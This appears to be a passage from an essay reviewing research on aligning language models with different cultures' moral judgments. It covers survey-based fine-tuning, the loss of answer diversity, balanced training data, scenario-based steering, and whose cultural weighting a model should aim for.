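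Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, avoided human training data. Their method, CultureSPA, gives a Llama 3 model 260 World Values Survey questions as examples, and the model writes about 13,000 new ones. The model then answers each question once as itself and once as a person from each of 18 countries. When a country's answer differs from the model's own, the country's answer goes into the training data, which came to 62,127 examples.

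On the original survey questions, CultureSPA raised the average match with the 18 countries from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100, or to 68.0 with a variant that asks the model to consider how cultures relate to one another. Using that request as a prompt, without any training, brought the score to 67.5, so prompting did about as well and takes less computation. Xu and colleagues used only the survey to test how well CultureSPA matched each culture, and the training data add no information about a country beyond what the model already had. If a model has a stereotype of how Nigerians judge accidents, this method would reinforce it.

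### More accurate, but less varied

Results on new survey questions are better. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned the open model Tulu 3 70B on 100,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to 15 World Values Survey questions, then tested it on six other questions. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Accuracy on the new questions rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent.

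The predictions also became too uniform. Their standard deviation within a country averaged 64 percent of the real respondents' before this training and 50 percent afterwards. In Nigeria it was 11 percent, compared with 70 to 87 percent in the five Western countries. When Ziaei asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between matching cultures and preserving diversity.

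A loss of variety in a model's answers can change the intent share, even though the share uses averages, if the model learns to give the most common answer. Suppose 60 percent of a village rate an accident as 2 and 40 percent rate it as 7. The average is 4, but a model rewarded for guessing individual ratings correctly should always output 2. Its ratings would then appear more lenient toward accidents than the village's.

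Improving a model for one group can also make another group the one it matches worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 63 groups in the United States, Poland and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst. In the Polish model Bielik-11B, this reduced the mismatch by 16.8 percent, and all five groups benefited. The groups that Bielik matched worst were elderly Americans before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards.

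### Balancing the data

Another approach is to balance the opinions in the training data from the start. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how closely models follow that balance. They chose survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways and trained base models on mixtures in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

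Models that answered directly exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. A model whose training data were 70 percent Democratic would side with Democrats on more than 70 percent of the questions it had trained on. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the proportions in the data. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers.

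Balanced data can correct a model that already leans one way, depending on the training method. Liu and colleagues found that it worked with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another, correcting a strongly partisan model required data with a clear majority from the other side.

The early stages of fine-tuning may be the best place to intervene. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set a model's stance on topics such as abortion, and that later preference training on two popular data sets hardly changed it. Liu and colleagues did shift models with preference training, but they used deliberately one-sided data. Ziaei's results also point to the supervised stage. The base model behind Tulu 3 produced equally varied answers for Western and other countries. After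 supervised fine-tuning, its answers varied 81 percent as much as people's answers did for Western countries, and 43 percent as much for other countries.

There is less evidence that adding text in other languages helps. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested AceGPT-7B, a model with additional training on Arabic text, and found that its answers did not move toward Arab values. But the test used ten questions in English, and the model might answer differently in Arabic. Farid and colleagues traced models' moral answers to training texts whose sources and cultural origins varied considerably between languages, so more Arabic text might mainly affect a model's answers in Arabic.

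### From questionnaires to dilemmas

None of these training experiments tested models on stories about accidents or failed attempts. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) came closest to connecting survey values with concrete cases in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned ten World Values Survey topics into 600 dilemmas. A question about the importance of religion, for example, became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

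The researchers also asked 65 people in Vietnam to answer both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten topics. With so few participants, the study may have missed some real links, but training a model on a country's survey answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn how people there decide actual cases. The answers from the three models in the experiment also looked more secular and more focused on self-expression in the dilemmas than in the survey.

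Dang and colleagues pushed models' activations toward one end of a value scale, such as traditional rather than secular, without retraining the models. This also shifted the models' choices on the scale from survival to self-expression, much as the two scales go together in human surveys. Similarly, training a model to hold more communal values might make it judge accidents more harshly, because it has learned to associate the two. Its judgments would then be closer to those of Yasawans but further from those of Indo-Fijians, who live communally but weigh intent heavily.

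Ratings of accidents and failed attempts would be more suitable training data than answers about divorce or religion. Adding stories about social norms worked in one of the three models, which is a modest reason to expect these ratings to work better. Researchers would have to keep some kinds of story out of the training data to test whether the model had learned something general. If a model trained on how Yasawans judge thefts also judged poisonings as they do, it would have learned more than a rule about theft.

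### Whose weighting should a model learn?

Even with a perfect training method, a developer would have to choose what weighting to aim for. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares models with people in one country, with all speakers of a language, and with a weighted average of everyone surveyed worldwide, and any of these could be the target. A developer could also choose one standard for the model to apply everywhere, regardless of the surveys.

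Matching the weighting to the user's society makes sense when the advice has to work among people there. If a man on Yasawa has accidentally injured a neighbor and asks how to make amends, an assistant that treats him as nearly blameless may lead him to offer an apology that the neighbor's family finds insulting. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that models should serve the values of people in many cultures.

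People within a society disagree, and those with the least power may disagree with the norm most. If a model matched each country's average survey answer, it would treat a husband's violence as easier to justify when talking to a Kenyan woman than when talking to a woman in a country with a lower average. Countries are also poor units of culture. An average for Fiji would mix Yasawans with Indo-Fijians, who weigh intent very differently. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains the models that score answers during fine-tuning to reflect particular countries' preferences, lists this use of countries among its main risks. It also cautions that its test counts only country-specific preferences that conflict with a global model, which isn't the same as capturing a culture's authentic values.

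With a global average, developers would not have to guess where a user belongs, and no single country would set the norm. Liu and colleagues make a related argument for balance, that a model which consistently prefers one group represents the other poorly. But an average can describe a position that hardly anyone holds. Averaging the effects for Yasawans and North Americans gives an intent share of 0.56 for badness, which is too high for one group and too low for the other. If the average is weighted by population, India and China count most and small societies count for almost nothing. A model can also take a side on every question and still get a perfectly balanced score on Liu and colleagues' measure, if it sides with Democrats on half of the questions and Republicans on the other half.

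A single standard gives the same act the same judgment everywhere. Two people on a worldwide platform who cause the same accident could reasonably object if a model excused one and condemned the other because of where they live. A single standard can also protect people from harmful local norms, such as acceptance of wife beating. But somebody has to choose the standard. If nobody chooses one deliberately, the model will apply whatever it absorbed in training, and models' questionnaire answers tend to resemble Western ones. Applying that default everywhere is harder to defend for accidents than for domestic violence. Curtin and colleagues suggest that ignoring intent can keep two clans from fighting over whether a killing was deliberate, so a model that always excuses accidents might make such a dispute worse.

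Separating the task of predicting people's judgments from that of giving advice resolves part of the disagreement. If a user asks what Kenyans think about wife beating, a model should report that opinions vary, and Ziaei is right to count a uniform "never" as an error. If a Kenyan asks whether it is acceptable, supporters of a single standard want the model to say "never". Even if a model predicted exactly how Yasawans and North Americans judge the man who accidentally injured his neighbor, people could still disagree about how much weight its advice should give to his innocent intention.
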